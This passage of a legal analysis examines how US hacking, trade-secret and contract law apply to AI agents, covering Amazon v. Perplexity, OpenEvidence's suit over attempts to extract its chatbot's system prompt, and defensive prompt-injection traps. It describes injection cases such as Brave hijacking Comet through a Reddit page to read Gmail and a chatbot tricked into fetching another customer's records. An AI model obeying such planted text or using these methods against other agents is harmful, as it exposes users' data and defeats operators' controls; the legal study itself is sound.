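Amazon asked a larger group of the court's judges to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had applied the wrong standard of review and that such a ruling should not "occupy the field" where there was so little case law (*Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review Of Agentic AI Injunction*, Mealey's, 2026). The court refused on 10 September (*Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, MediaPost, 2026).

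Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did. The accusation could matter a great deal, because the panel's conclusion depended on what those servers did. Amazon had also begun to block Muse, Meta's new assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Both moves relied on contract law rather than hacking law.

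### What the ruling left open

The panel never decided whether Amazon had authorized the access. If a later court finds that a company did enter a website through its agent, *Power Ventures* still applies, and the owner's refusal could be decisive. The panel was also predicting who would win based on the evidence so far, and the evidence at trial could be different.

The judges expressly declined to say whether, on other facts, Perplexity might control the assistant "in such a way as to gain entry to Amazon's servers". Cooley reads this as leaving room for claims against companies whose agents act with more autonomy or communicate with a website more directly. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent is an obvious candidate for such a claim because, as Wu notes, it works on a virtual computer that OpenAI provides, so its requests don't pass through the user's machine. Wilson Sonsini advises companies that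 offer agents to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the websites their agents visit.

That advice is prudent, but it makes a lot depend on an engineering choice. *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* gives two contrasting examples. If Perplexity put a smaller model on the customer's computer, the agent would work without connecting to Perplexity, but Amazon would presumably object just as much. Alternatively, a browser maker could make users' machines run commands that no user had asked for. The traffic would come from the users' computers, yet most people would say that the browser maker was visiting the website.

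Courts have had similar trouble with older technology. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the ruling as a correction of bad precedent. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and comments on the same page, is less sure where it leads. He recalls a case about a remote video recorder in which the court held that customers made the copies because they pressed the button. In 2007, however, Ticketmaster won against a company whose software let ticket brokers buy up scarce tickets. The facts are somewhat murky, but Goldman reads them as showing that the brokers operated the software while the company kept helping them by routing their requests through many internet addresses, which made them harder to block. Perplexity's continuing role may be closer to that company's than to a browser seller's.

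The ruling also leaves users in an odd position. The panel wanted to protect them from being treated as Perplexity's accomplices, but it did so by treating them as the ones who access Amazon. Their permission to use their own accounts probably protects them under the CFAA, though perhaps not if Amazon's ban on unlabelled agents limits that permission. The panel confirmed in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon could also close the accounts of customers who use Comet, but Wu found nothing in the record suggesting it had.

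Claims for breach of contract and for torts, which are civil wrongs such as trespass, also remain possible. The panel wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI."

### Owners' control and users' choice

Amazon's best argument is about security. A customer can accept a risk to their own account, but not on behalf of Amazon, which fraud would also harm, or other customers, who may read fake reviews posted by a hijacked agent. The browser company Brave showed that Comet could be hijacked when it asked the agent to summarize a Reddit page that contained a prompt injection. The attack took over the user's Perplexity account and extracted email from their Gmail. Amazon cannot watch for hijacked agents if it cannot tell agents from customers. Kaba also complains in the letter that Perplexity's terms let it collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility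 for keeping them safe.

Owners have a broader interest in choosing their business partners. An Amazon spokesperson quoted by Constantin compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which Amazon says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Goldman asks why the law should not support an owner's clear refusal, since anyone who runs a server needs the power to turn away hostile visitors. Without legal support, an owner has to keep building new blocks, and Comet got past Amazon's first one in a day.

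The case for the user's permission is that a browser works for the person who runs it. People already block advertisements, translate pages and use screen readers without asking each website. *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* points out that Amazon sells prominent places in its search results, so a customer may sensibly prefer software that ignores sponsored products. The post also defends Perplexity's browser for identifying itself as Chrome. Other browsers based on Chrome's code often send Chrome's user-agent string, which itself contains the names of Mozilla and Safari because websites used to give unfamiliar browsers worse service. If Amazon's theory were right, a website could forbid ad blockers in its terms and then sue the maker of any browser that included one.

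Concerns about competition strengthen the case for counting the user's permission over the owner's. Atkins (2026), in *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*, reports Perplexity's argument that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with advertisements. Amazon's own agent, Buy for Me, makes purchases on other retailers' websites. If every owner had a veto backed by criminal law, those retailers could use it against Amazon.

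Civil liberties groups and parts of the technology industry supported Perplexity in amicus briefs, which outsiders file to advise a court. The ACLU and the Knight First Amendment Institute asked the court to reverse the injunction in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026). They also urged the judges to reject Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation supported Perplexity in its own *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), joined by Firefox maker Mozilla and the AI research group EleutherAI. Associations of retailers, news publishers and airlines also filed briefs, so the question worries businesses beyond Amazon.

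The security argument is much stronger for labelling agents than for excluding them. An owner that could recognize agents could limit what they buy or ask the customer to confirm a purchase. But the same label would let the owner shut out every competitor's agent, and Perplexity had reason to expect Amazon to do this. In its public response to the dispute, quoted in Digital Commerce 360 (2025), Amazon complained that it had "repeatedly requested that Perplexity remove Amazon from the Comet experience".

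Legislation could offer both sides something by requiring agents to identify themselves and forbidding large platforms to reject them for competitive reasons. In June 2026, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia proposed the Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act, or AI AGENT Act, whose name suggests a similar approach. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes it as a federal framework for consumer-facing agents. A law limited to consumer-facing agents might settle Amazon's dispute with Perplexity but do little for a company's purchasing agent.

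### A presumption of authorization

Wu proposes that courts ask whom the agent was acting for, regardless of where its software runs. If an agent follows its user's directions, courts would presume that the company providing it has the user's permission to enter the system. The system's owner could overcome the presumption by showing that the provider had used a particular visit for its own purposes.

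The idea comes from the law of agency, which governs people who act for others. An agent's authority covers what the principal asked for and whatever is necessary or incidental to it. A shopper who asks for a case of water therefore authorizes the provider to process the pages needed to buy it, but not to use the login to gather material for another product.

Wu also draws on *Van Buren*. A police sergeant accepted money to look up a licence plate in a database he was entitled to search. His department's policy forbade such searches, but the Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because the test was whether he could enter that part of the system at all. Wu sees Amazon's objection to Comet as a similar restriction on how customers use accounts they may enter.

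The proposal's treatment of the technical block is its hardest part to defend. Besides stating a policy, Amazon blocked Comet, and Perplexity changed Comet to regain access. Wu answers that the customer's password still worked and that Amazon had blocked only the choice of software. But *Van Buren* left open which kinds of limits count as closing the gate, so a court could reasonably see the block as one of them.

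The proposal at least fits *Power Ventures*, since Power was using its access for its own campaign. It would be harder to apply to a provider with mixed motives, which might complete a purchase faithfully but also keep the screenshots to improve its model, or favour shops that pay it a commission. The website's owner never sees the user's instruction, so it would struggle to show that a visit had served the provider. Wu expects the evidence to come from the owner's server records and from documents disclosed during a lawsuit, which would help Amazon more than it would help a small shop.

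### Company A asks for a price

Company A's buying agent probably falls outside the Ninth Circuit's holding, which favored Perplexity because a customer stood between it and Amazon. If A runs its agent on its own servers, they send the price request directly to B's servers, without a customer's browser relaying it. The user is A's own employee, acting for A, so even a court that insisted on finding a person behind the tool would probably identify A.

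The holding could be more useful to the developer. If A's software sends B's replies to a model on the developer's servers and receives text back, the developer is in much the same position as Perplexity, because it supplies instructions to a system that someone else has connected to the target. Wu's presumption would do little for A, because it would pass the employee's permission on to the agent, and the employee has the same permission as A.

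Whether A may ask for a price therefore depends on authorization. B put its sales agent online to receive such requests. Unless B gives notice otherwise, it would be strange to read that invitation as covering questions typed by a person but not the same questions sent by software.

B's reply that it deals only with people makes the answer less certain. If anyone can open B's chat window without logging in, A can cite *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, where the Ninth Circuit held that collecting publicly available data was not access "without authorization". Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) notes that this part of the decision remains binding, although LinkedIn later won on its contract claim. A chat window that composes an answer differs somewhat from a public page, but it is closer to one than to a customer's private account. If B requires an account and has closed A's, *Power Ventures* is the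 closer precedent, and A would be at real risk if its agent came back under another name. What A's agent may do once B has let it in is a separate question, as is whether B's terms bind A as a contract.

To sue under the CFAA, B would also have to show the $5,000 of loss. Answering one question about price costs almost nothing. But in its dispute with Perplexity, Amazon counted as loss the cost of tracing Perplexity's agent and building defences against it, so most of B's loss might be what it spent keeping A out.

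## Is it hacking to send another company's agent text meant to mislead it?

Once company B has put a sales agent online for strangers to talk to, company A's buying agent needs no further permission to send it a message. But the CFAA also applies to anyone who "exceeds authorized access", which it defines as using permitted access to a computer to obtain or alter information one is not entitled to obtain or alter. A separate provision punishes people who damage a computer by sending something to it. A message that tricks B's agent into reciting its instructions could conceivably fall under either provision.

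### Gates and public pages

The leading case on exceeding authorized access is *Van Buren v. United States*, about a police sergeant who took money to look up a licence plate. In 2021 the Supreme Court held 6–3 that people exceed their access only when they obtain information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or folders. Someone who uses permitted data for an improper purpose does not exceed their access (Cotter, 2026, *How 2 Tech Statutes Are Being Applied To Agentic AI*). The Court called its test a "gates-up-or-down" inquiry. The sergeant's login gave him access to the database, so the gate was up and his motive didn't matter.

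The majority worried about how a broader reading would affect ordinary people. If breaking a computer-use policy were enough to violate the statute, the law would criminalize "a breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity" (quoted in Schwarz, *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*). The Court did not decide whether only a technical barrier can make access unauthorized.

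In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, the Ninth Circuit applied the test to public web pages. hiQ collected profiles that LinkedIn's members had made public. LinkedIn put up technical measures against it and sent a letter warning that further access would violate the CFAA. hiQ won a preliminary injunction in 2017, which the Ninth Circuit upheld, and upheld again in 2022 after the Supreme Court sent the case back following *Van Buren*. The Ninth Circuit reasoned that the public parts of websites "lack limitations on access", so there was no gate for LinkedIn's letter to close. Facebook's letter to Power Ventures had more effect because Power was accessing password-protected accounts.

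Anyone can use a public chat window without logging in, just as anyone can view a public LinkedIn profile. But the profile page contains only what LinkedIn has decided to show, while a sales agent bases its answers on material that visitors never see, which may include its instructions, B's lowest price and other customers' records. A visitor may therefore be free to chat with the agent but still face a second gate between the conversation and that material. The dispute is whether an agent's tendency to withhold information can count as such a gate.

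### OpenEvidence's complaint

A lawsuit between two medical AI companies raised this question. OpenEvidence, based in Massachusetts, runs a chatbot that answers doctors' questions from the medical literature. Members of the public could ask two questions a week, answered by a model trained on less data. Health professionals who registered with a National Provider Identifier, a number the United States government assigns them, had unlimited use of a stronger model.

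In February 2025 OpenEvidence sued Pathway Medical, a Canadian competitor. Its *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025) alleges that a Pathway co-founder registered with the number of a professional in Florida. It also alleges that in November 2024 he or she sent OpenEvidence's chatbot dozens of messages meant to extract its system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, and disguised some of these requests as questions about a drug. OpenEvidence sued under the CFAA, trade secret law and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids circumventing technology that protects copyrighted works. It also claimed breach of contract and unfair competition.

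The complaint accepts that AI companies test each other's products, which it compares to a soda maker buying and tasting a competitor's drink. It compares prompt injection to sneaking into the competitor's premises for the recipe. This usefully distinguishes studying what a system produces from extracting what makes it work. The comparison to sneaking in is less convincing, because a customer can receive that information in a chatbot's reply without going anywhere else.

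Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) describes a single 15-minute chat in which the chatbot kept replying that the questions were outside its scope. Pathway argued that its co-founder, a doctor in Canada, had no American number and had signed up under a real name. It added that OpenEvidence's own staff had registered with Pathway using invalid numbers. Its main argument under the CFAA was that anyone could use OpenEvidence's website without a login, so under *hiQ* there was no gate restricting access.

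That argument has a weakness, because people without an account got only two questions a week and a weaker model, while whoever entered the Florida number got much more. Asking for a professional's number before granting full access is a recognizable gate, even if it is easy to get past, so OpenEvidence had a better claim about the registration than about the messages.

### Whether a refusal is a gate

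The strongest argument for treating the messages as hacking predates the lawsuit. In *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, Kilovaty (2024) reasons that software determines what an AI system may produce, and that the test under *Van Buren* is whether technology blocks the user. On this reasoning, a user who deliberately gets past the restriction has gone through a closed gate. Kilovaty compares this to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. Orin Kerr, a scholar of computer crime law, considers SQL injection plainly illegal. On Kilovaty's view, it doesn't matter that a model composes its answer on the spot, because the user still obtains information from a computer. Researchers have also found strings of odd characters that make a model drop its restrictions, and using one helps prove intent because hardly anyone would type it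 by accident.

Kilovaty concedes that the gate may be hard to identify. Kerr distinguishes a real barrier from a "speed bump", and nobody has said how good an AI system's restrictions must be to count as a barrier. A password check rejects a wrong password every time, but an AI system's refusals are probabilistic. Even the better models in Li and Shi's negotiation tests sometimes leaked what they had been told to withhold. A user who rephrases a question after a refusal may not know whether the refusal was a prohibition or a misunderstanding.

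It is also only partly true that software sets the restriction. B can install a separate program that blocks any reply containing its lowest price. More often, an operator tells the model in plain English not to reveal the figure and relies on training to make it comply. Such an instruction is more like a workplace rule than a technical barrier. The sergeant in *Van Buren* did not exceed his access even though he broke a rule that applied to him, and A's agent has never seen the rule that B gave to its own agent.

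The comparison with SQL injection is also weaker than it seems, because programmers know how to keep an attacker's text from running as a database command, but language models, as David C explained, have no such separation between data and instructions. The purpose of *Van Buren*'s test is to let people know in advance where they may not go, which is difficult when even the system's designers cannot locate the boundary. This weighs against the argument that the law should supply the protection engineers cannot.

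Kerr's *Norms of Computer Trespass* (2016) ties authorization to shared expectations about how people properly use computers. On that approach, SQL injection is illegal because it violates those expectations. Expectations about chatbots are much less settled. Pathway pointed out that Anthropic publishes its system prompts. Many people also try to talk chatbots into absurdities for fun, and one car dealer's chatbot agreed to sell a Chevrolet for a dollar. If every successful attempt were unauthorized access, the CFAA would again cover a great deal of commonplace activity.

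The United States Copyright Office addressed a similar question in 2024, when it concluded that the Digital Millennium Copyright Act's ban on circumvention does not inhibit researchers who use adversarial prompts to get around a model's safeguards. Pathway attributes this conclusion to such prompts being technologically indistinguishable from ordinary ones. The conclusion does not bind a court applying the CFAA, but a court trying to identify an access barrier in a conversation would have the same difficulty telling the two kinds of prompt apart.

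The answer matters to researchers who test AI systems. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) described applying the CFAA to attacks on machine learning as complex and confusing. *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* (Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar, 2024) opens with a call by 23 AI experts for legal protection for people who test AI systems in good faith. It then examines different types of prompt injection under the statute, which is more useful than treating them all together because they differ in what the attacker gains.

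OpenEvidence's complaint contains a good example of a more serious type of attack. A shop's chatbot looks up the status of an order when a customer types its number. An attacker instead types a request for another customer's account data, and the chatbot fetches it. The shop gave the chatbot, but not the public, access to those records, so the attacker has used the chatbot to get around a real access restriction. The comparison with SQL injection works much better here than it does for a system prompt, which is already in the model's context during every conversation.

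This suggests asking whether the sender used the text to get something that separate access controls protected. The question fits *Van Buren*'s references to files, folders and databases, and it does not require a court to measure how firmly a model refused. This test would leave most attempts to extract a system prompt outside the CFAA. The outcome would also depend partly on how B built its system, so a company that put its customer records into the agent's instructions would have weaker protection than one that kept them in a database. That seems fair enough, since only B can make that choice.

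Attackers can also plant text in a web page or email and wait for somebody else's agent to read it. Khanna's *Ignore Prior Instructions* argues that, on a strict reading of *Van Buren*, nobody then enters a part of a computer that is off limits to them, because the attacker writes on a page the attacker controls and the agent uses only permissions it has. A court might avoid this result by treating the attacker as having entered through the agent, but it would then have to decide who counts as accessing a computer, a question that also divided Amazon and Perplexity.

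Khanna would amend the CFAA so that exceeding authorized access includes compelling an authorized system to act outside the objectives its user approved. The amendment would close the gap, but its scope would depend heavily on what "compelling" means. Few people would call it hacking if a seller's agent talked a buyer's agent into an unwanted warranty, though the buyer's agent would also be acting outside its user's objectives.

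### Trade secrets and the end of the lawsuits

Trade secret law may suit the extraction of instructions better than the CFAA, because it protects information wherever it is kept. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act requires that the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and that the information has value because others do not know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means. OpenEvidence called its system prompt a "crown jewel" and said only a handful of employees could see it.

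Rutledge (2025) asks whether details that a model freely gives out can still be a trade secret. The statute can support either answer. It treats misrepresentation as an improper way to learn a secret and reverse engineering as a proper one, and a competitor who poses as a patient's doctor to see how a chatbot responds is arguably doing both. The owner's precautions would also matter, such as training the model to refuse such requests and banning accounts that keep making them. David C would presumably advise the owner not to give the model the secret at all.

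Pathway had simpler arguments. OpenEvidence had not told the court what its prompt contained, even under seal. It had described attempts to get the prompt but alleged success only "on information and belief", the phrase lawyers use for things they suspect but cannot yet show. Pathway argued that a failed attempt is not misappropriation, which looks like its strongest point on the facts in the complaint. It made the same argument against the CFAA claim, but less convincingly, because the CFAA refers to obtaining "information" without requiring that it be secret, and even an uninformative reply from the chatbot is information of a kind.

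No judgment resolved these questions. In June 2025, OpenEvidence filed two more suits, one against Veracity Health and one against Doximity, whose engineers had allegedly posed as doctors (*Health Tech Startup Alleges Doximity Used Prompt Injection*). Doximity then bought Pathway. That October, OpenEvidence withdrew the Pathway case but kept the right to bring the claims again and planned to pursue them against Doximity, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). It settled with Veracity the same month (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health*, 2025) and with Doximity a year later (Hughes, *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*, 2026).

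### Damage caused by a message

The CFAA's damage provision doesn't require the sender to enter a computer. It covers anyone who knowingly causes "the transmission of a program, information, code, or command" and so intentionally damages a computer without authorization. Khanna treats it as an open question whether ordinary language fits these words. But because the list includes "information", a prosecutor may not need to show that an English sentence is code or a command. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) went further, suggesting that an image altered to fool a bank's system could count as code because the computer eventually converts it into code.

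The same paper proposed counting the bank's lost money as the damage, which is harder to accept. The CFAA defines damage as an impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information, and *Van Buren* associated the term with technological harms such as corrupted files. If B's agent agrees to a terrible price, B may lose money while its computer works as before. B could argue that an agent that has stopped following its owner's instructions has lost its integrity in a fairly literal sense.

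B's reply would be more convincing if the effect lasted. A manipulative message normally stops mattering when the conversation ends, but some agents keep a memory. If A's text changed the memory of B's agent so that it offered every later customer the same ruinous price, A would have altered stored data. When hackerbot-claw tried to replace the standing instructions of a project's reviewing agent, it attempted something similar. A could also impair the system's availability by sending so many messages that B's agent slowed down for other customers, even if every message was polite.

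To bring a civil suit, B would usually also need to show $5,000 of loss. OpenEvidence said it had spent well over that amount investigating and blocking Pathway's accounts. Pathway answered that the cost of shutting out a competitor who had harmed nothing does not count. The statute's definition of loss includes the reasonable cost of responding to an offence, which helps OpenEvidence, but the Supreme Court in *Van Buren* read the definition as focusing on technological harm. The threshold can decide a case. Schwarz recounts that a jury found Booking.com liable under the CFAA for access to the airline Ryanair's ticketing portal, but the court set the verdict aside because the loss was too small.

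### Traps for a hostile agent

B might prefer to defend itself by using the same weakness that A tried to exploit, leaving text in its own systems for an intruding agent to find. Schneier's post *Hiding Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* quotes an account of experiments at the security company Tracebit. The researchers placed prompt injections beside passwords, cryptographic keys and other secrets stored on Amazon's cloud service. The injections told the attacking model to do something that its developer's safeguards forbid, and the model shut down in response. This alone was often enough to stop an attack by an AI agent.

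The method depends on the intruding agent having safeguards and taking the text seriously. OpenAI had lowered its models' safeguards before the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, so such text might not have stopped those agents. An attacking agent might also recognize the text as a trap and ignore it, as the reviewing agent did with hackerbot-claw's text. B's own maintenance agents may have to read the same files, and B must then keep them from being misled too.

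American law gives B no general right to hack back. The CFAA exempts authorized investigative, protective and intelligence work by government agencies, but not retaliation by private companies. In 2017 and 2019, Representative Tom Graves of Georgia introduced the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, which would have given victims a defence to prosecution for some measures they took on an attacker's computer. Congress did not pass it. The legal risk of a trap therefore depends mostly on what it does outside B's own systems.

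Text that only makes the intruding agent stop is probably the safest kind. B has not entered A's computer, because A's agent collected the text from a place it had no permission to enter. A could argue that B impaired the availability of its agent, but it would first have to admit that the agent was there without permission. Fake passwords and fake customer records, which security teams have long used as decoys, carry even less risk as long as they don't affect the computer of whoever takes them.

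If B's text makes A's agent delete A's files or send A's passwords to B, however, B would be causing damage on purpose or obtaining information through an agent it had hijacked, and no exemption would cover B just because A started it. B might also hurt the wrong company. One of the OpenAI agents worked partly from an application belonging to a Modal customer, so a trap that wiped the intruder's machine could have destroyed that customer's work.

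Where B leaves the text also matters. Ordinary customers have no reason to read instructions hidden beside a cryptographic key, but their shopping agents read product pages. Text planted on a product page to confuse hostile agents would also confuse customers' agents, and a shop that used such text to steer those agents towards expensive products would be cheating its customers. The filing in Schneier's post is an awkward case of this kind, because somebody hid instructions for AI in a document that opposing lawyers and court staff have good reason to read.

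B also takes a risk if it argues in court that misleading an agent amounts to entering the computer behind it. If the court agrees, A can make the same argument about B's traps. B could respond that A's agent came to it uninvited, but that would not help with text on a page open to everyone.

### The one-dollar sale and the leaked password

When A's agent tries to make B's agent reveal its instructions, B has a weak CFAA claim if the chat is open to the public. A has not entered a separate area to reach the instructions, and *hiQ* favours people who use what a website offers to everyone. B's claim is stronger if A's agent registered under a false identity to get into the chat, or if its text made B's agent fetch records from a protected database. If the instructions contain B's lowest price, B may also have a trade secret claim, since the value of that figure to B depends on buyers not knowing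 it. As in the Pathway case, B would have to show that A obtained the figure.

The attempt to buy for one dollar fits the CFAA even less well, because getting a low price doesn't damage a computer. Fraud law is a more natural fit. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* predicts that prosecutors will add charges of wire fraud, which means using electronic communications in a scheme to get money or property by deception. The wording of the message would matter for that charge, since text that pretends to come from B's sales manager contains a lie, while text that only tells B's agent to ignore its instructions is not obviously false. B can also refuse to ship the goods and leave A to argue that the sale was binding.

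The leaked password largely removes the disagreement about gates. The customer database is off limits to outsiders and protected by a password, so even someone who thinks that no conversation can amount to hacking should accept that A's agent went through a closed gate. A could not treat the leak as permission, because B never authorized its sales agent to let outsiders into the customer records. The fact that A's agent copied nothing would not help A much either, because reading a record is enough to obtain information from it. B could probably reach $5,000 in loss just by finding out what the agent had seen, and prosecutors can charge the basic offence without proving any loss. They would still have to prove that the access was intentional, even though nobody at A had read the agent's messages.

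## Can terms of service bind an agent or the company behind it?

Company B could use its terms of service, instead of hacking law, to control what company A's buying agent does. The terms could ban automated buyers, limit the number of questions or forbid attempts to extract the instructions given to B's agent. The Ninth Circuit left this option open when it ruled against Amazon, and The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* (2026) predicts that companies will rely on it more. But the terms may not bind A, because a contract requires agreement and nobody at A has read them.

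### Contracts that nobody read

People often agree to terms they haven't read. Courts generally ask whether they had fair notice of the terms and did something that showed agreement, such as clicking a button. Nobody clicks anything when two programs deal with each other, a problem American legislatures addressed long before language models existed.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model statute that every state except New York has adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program that acts or responds without a person reviewing each action. Under *Section 14* of the version the Massachusetts General Court enacted, two such agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". The drafters reasoned that the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. On that view, A showed its intention by putting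 a buying agent to work, and B by putting a sales agent online.

The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also recognizes contracts made by electronic agents, provided that the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The act does not specify how to attribute an action to a person. This omission hardly mattered for vending machines and ordering systems with fixed rules, but a language model may accept terms its operator never considered.

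The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) addressed this in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in 2024 and published with an official guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). The Model Law is a template with no legal force until a country enacts it. It lets the parties agree on a procedure for attributing a system's actions. If they haven't, it attributes an action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. The guide's relevant factors include who deploys the system, who controls its operating limits and who benefits. All three point to A rather than to the developer of its model. Under the Model Law, A cannot avoid attribution because the result was unexpected, or excuse a rule violation because software committed it.

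The guide describes automated systems as tools "with no independent will or legal personality". Terms of service can therefore bind only a person or company, not an agent. They don't automatically bind the agent's developer, since a company that never accepted B's terms is not a party to them.

### Terms accepted and terms posted

Terms that a visitor must accept before continuing usually bind the visitor. If B requires an account and A's agent ticks the box to accept B's terms, A will struggle to argue that it never agreed, because it sent the agent to do business on websites that routinely require this.

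Terms that a website only posts behind a link are much harder to enforce. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), a federal appeals court in New York refused to enforce terms that users could have found only by scrolling past the download button. But the same court was stricter with a repeat visitor in *Register.com v. Verio* (2004). Verio's software queried a database of domain-name owners every day, and the terms appeared only with each answer. The court compared Verio to someone who takes an apple from a roadside stand every day and sees the price only after biting into it. That person might be excused for the first apple, but not for later ones, because by then they know the price. If B's terms accompanied every reply, A's 2,000 queries would likewise count against it.

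But Verio's staff admitted that they knew the terms, whereas at A only the agent has processed them. Courts have not yet settled whether text that an agent processes gives its operator notice. There is a good case that it should, because lack of time is an unconvincing excuse for not reading the small print when software can process all of it in seconds. However, if any text an agent takes in could bind its operator, a website could hide terms where no person would look, which would be uncomfortably close to prompt injection. It would be fairer to count only terms that a person checking the page could also find.

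B can avoid most of this uncertainty by making buyers accept its terms or by writing to A directly. *Who's Really at the Keyboard?* (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026) advises retailers to ban automated agents explicitly and to obtain consent in a way customers will notice.

### What companies forbid

Amazon's *Conditions of Use* (2025) requires an agent to identify itself in its user-agent string, answer truthfully when asked whether it is a computer, and not get around blocks. Amazon may also tell any agent to stay away. ConductAtlas' *Agent Transparency and Technical Requirements*, a record from a service that monitors companies' terms, shows that the clause was still in place in August 2026. The clause covers anyone who will "use, allow, enable, or cause the deployment of an Agent". The word "enable" seems aimed at companies such as Perplexity, but the terms cannot bind a company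 that never agreed to them.

eBay is stricter. Its user agreement already banned robots and "other automated means" without its permission. Morton (2026), in *eBay Explicitly Bans AI “Buy For Me” Agents*, compares this with the version in force since 20 February 2026, which adds "buy-for-me agents, LLM-driven bots" and any process that tries to place orders without human review. The old wording probably covered shopping agents, and eBay itself called the change a clarification. But customers can no longer easily say they didn't realize that an assistant counted as a robot.

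Both companies wrote these clauses mainly for consumer shopping, and they would suit B poorly. Amazon's licence also excludes commercial use and "any collection and use of any product listings, descriptions, or prices". In B's terms, that wording, read literally, would forbid A's first question about price, which B wants buyers to ask. A limit of, say, 50 price queries a day would be easier to follow and enforce.

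Bans on reverse engineering may not cover the instructions given to a model. Amazon forbids users to derive the "underlying components" of its software, and gives a model and its weights as examples. OpenAI's terms of use of December 2024 similarly prohibited attempts to discover the underlying components of its services, including models and algorithms. Neither clause mentions instructions. A system prompt may well be an underlying component, but courts often read unclear standard terms against the company that wrote them, so B should name its agent's instructions in its terms if it wants to protect them.

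### What a breach costs

Violating terms of service that ban certain uses is generally a civil matter, because under *Van Buren* such a ban does not count as a ban on access. Since 2022 the Department of Justice has told federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges merely because someone violated a website's terms. The same conduct can still be a crime for another reason, such as fraud.

Contract damages compensate for a loss and do not punish. If each of B's 2,000 replies cost one cent in computing, B's computing loss would be $20. B's main complaint is that A learned B's lowest price, but to recover the lost margin, B would have to prove that A would otherwise have paid more.

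Some companies set the damages for a breach in their terms. The social network X has claimed $15,000 for every million posts that someone accesses in a day in breach of its terms. American courts enforce such a clause if the sum is a reasonable estimate of the loss, but not if it is a penalty. A court order to stop can matter more than the money. After LinkedIn won its contract claim against hiQ, the two companies agreed in 2022 to a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent ban on scraping.

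B might also sue the company that supplied the agent, even if the two have no contract. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), Wilson Sonsini's blog, lists tortious interference among the claims that the Ninth Circuit left open. Tortious interference usually means knowingly inducing someone to break a contract, so it would help B to send the supplier its terms first.

### Heavy querying as trespass

If A never agreed to anything, B could sue for trespass to chattels. In 2000, a federal court stopped an aggregator from crawling eBay, but it was less worried about that one crawler than about others that might follow if it were allowed to continue.

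*Intel v. Hamidi* (2003) makes B's claim much harder in California. Kourosh Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, sent six mass emails to Intel's employees over nearly two years, and Intel's staff spent time reading them and trying to block them. The state's Supreme Court required actual harm to the computers and ruled 4–3 against Intel. The majority did not count the staff's distraction as such harm, and it held that Intel could not treat its own efforts to block the emails as an injury. Under the CFAA, by contrast, such efforts can count as loss.

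2,000 queries over four hours is about eight a minute, which a commercial sales agent should be able to handle. B's lost bargaining position is not an injury to its computer, just as Intel's lost working time was not an injury to Intel's. B could argue that a language model's reply costs more to produce than a web page, but a slightly larger bill is weak evidence of impairment. B would have a stronger case if it could show that the queries delayed other customers, or that a hundred buyers were likely to send similar numbers of queries.

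### robots.txt

Many website owners also publish a robots.txt file, which lists the parts of a site that automated visitors should not access. EcommerceBytes' *eBay Bans AI Shopping Agents, Updates Arbitration Provision* reports that eBay added "buy for me" agents to this file months before it changed its user agreement. Crawlers can ignore the file, and the 2022 technical standard for it states that the file's rules "are not a form of access authorization".

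A robots.txt file by itself neither forms a contract nor blocks access, since nobody has to accept it before entering a site. In *Ziff Davis v. OpenAI* (2025), a federal judge in New York rejected the argument that ignoring robots.txt circumvents a technical control under copyright law, comparing the file to a sign asking people to keep off the grass.

A file that states B's objection can still be evidence. If A's agent fetched the file and carried on, B can argue that A had notice of the objection, which would help B in a dispute about posted terms or implied permission. An owner's failure to object can also matter. In *Field v. Google* (2006), a court found that a writer had given Google an implied licence to store copies of his pages, partly because he knew about a tag that would have prevented this and chose not to use it.

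It is risky to infer much from a missing robots.txt file, however, because crawlers can treat a failure to fetch it as either permission or refusal. Amazon tells website owners that when its crawlers cannot fetch the file, they behave as if it does not exist. The technical standard instead requires a crawler to assume a complete ban if a server error makes the file unreachable.

The file is also a poor fit for B's problem. B can use it to close a chat window's address to automated visitors, but not to let buyers ask about price while forbidding them to ask 2,000 times. A could also argue that the standard applies to crawlers, which collect pages from across the web, and not to an agent sent to buy something from one supplier.

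### False statements by an agent

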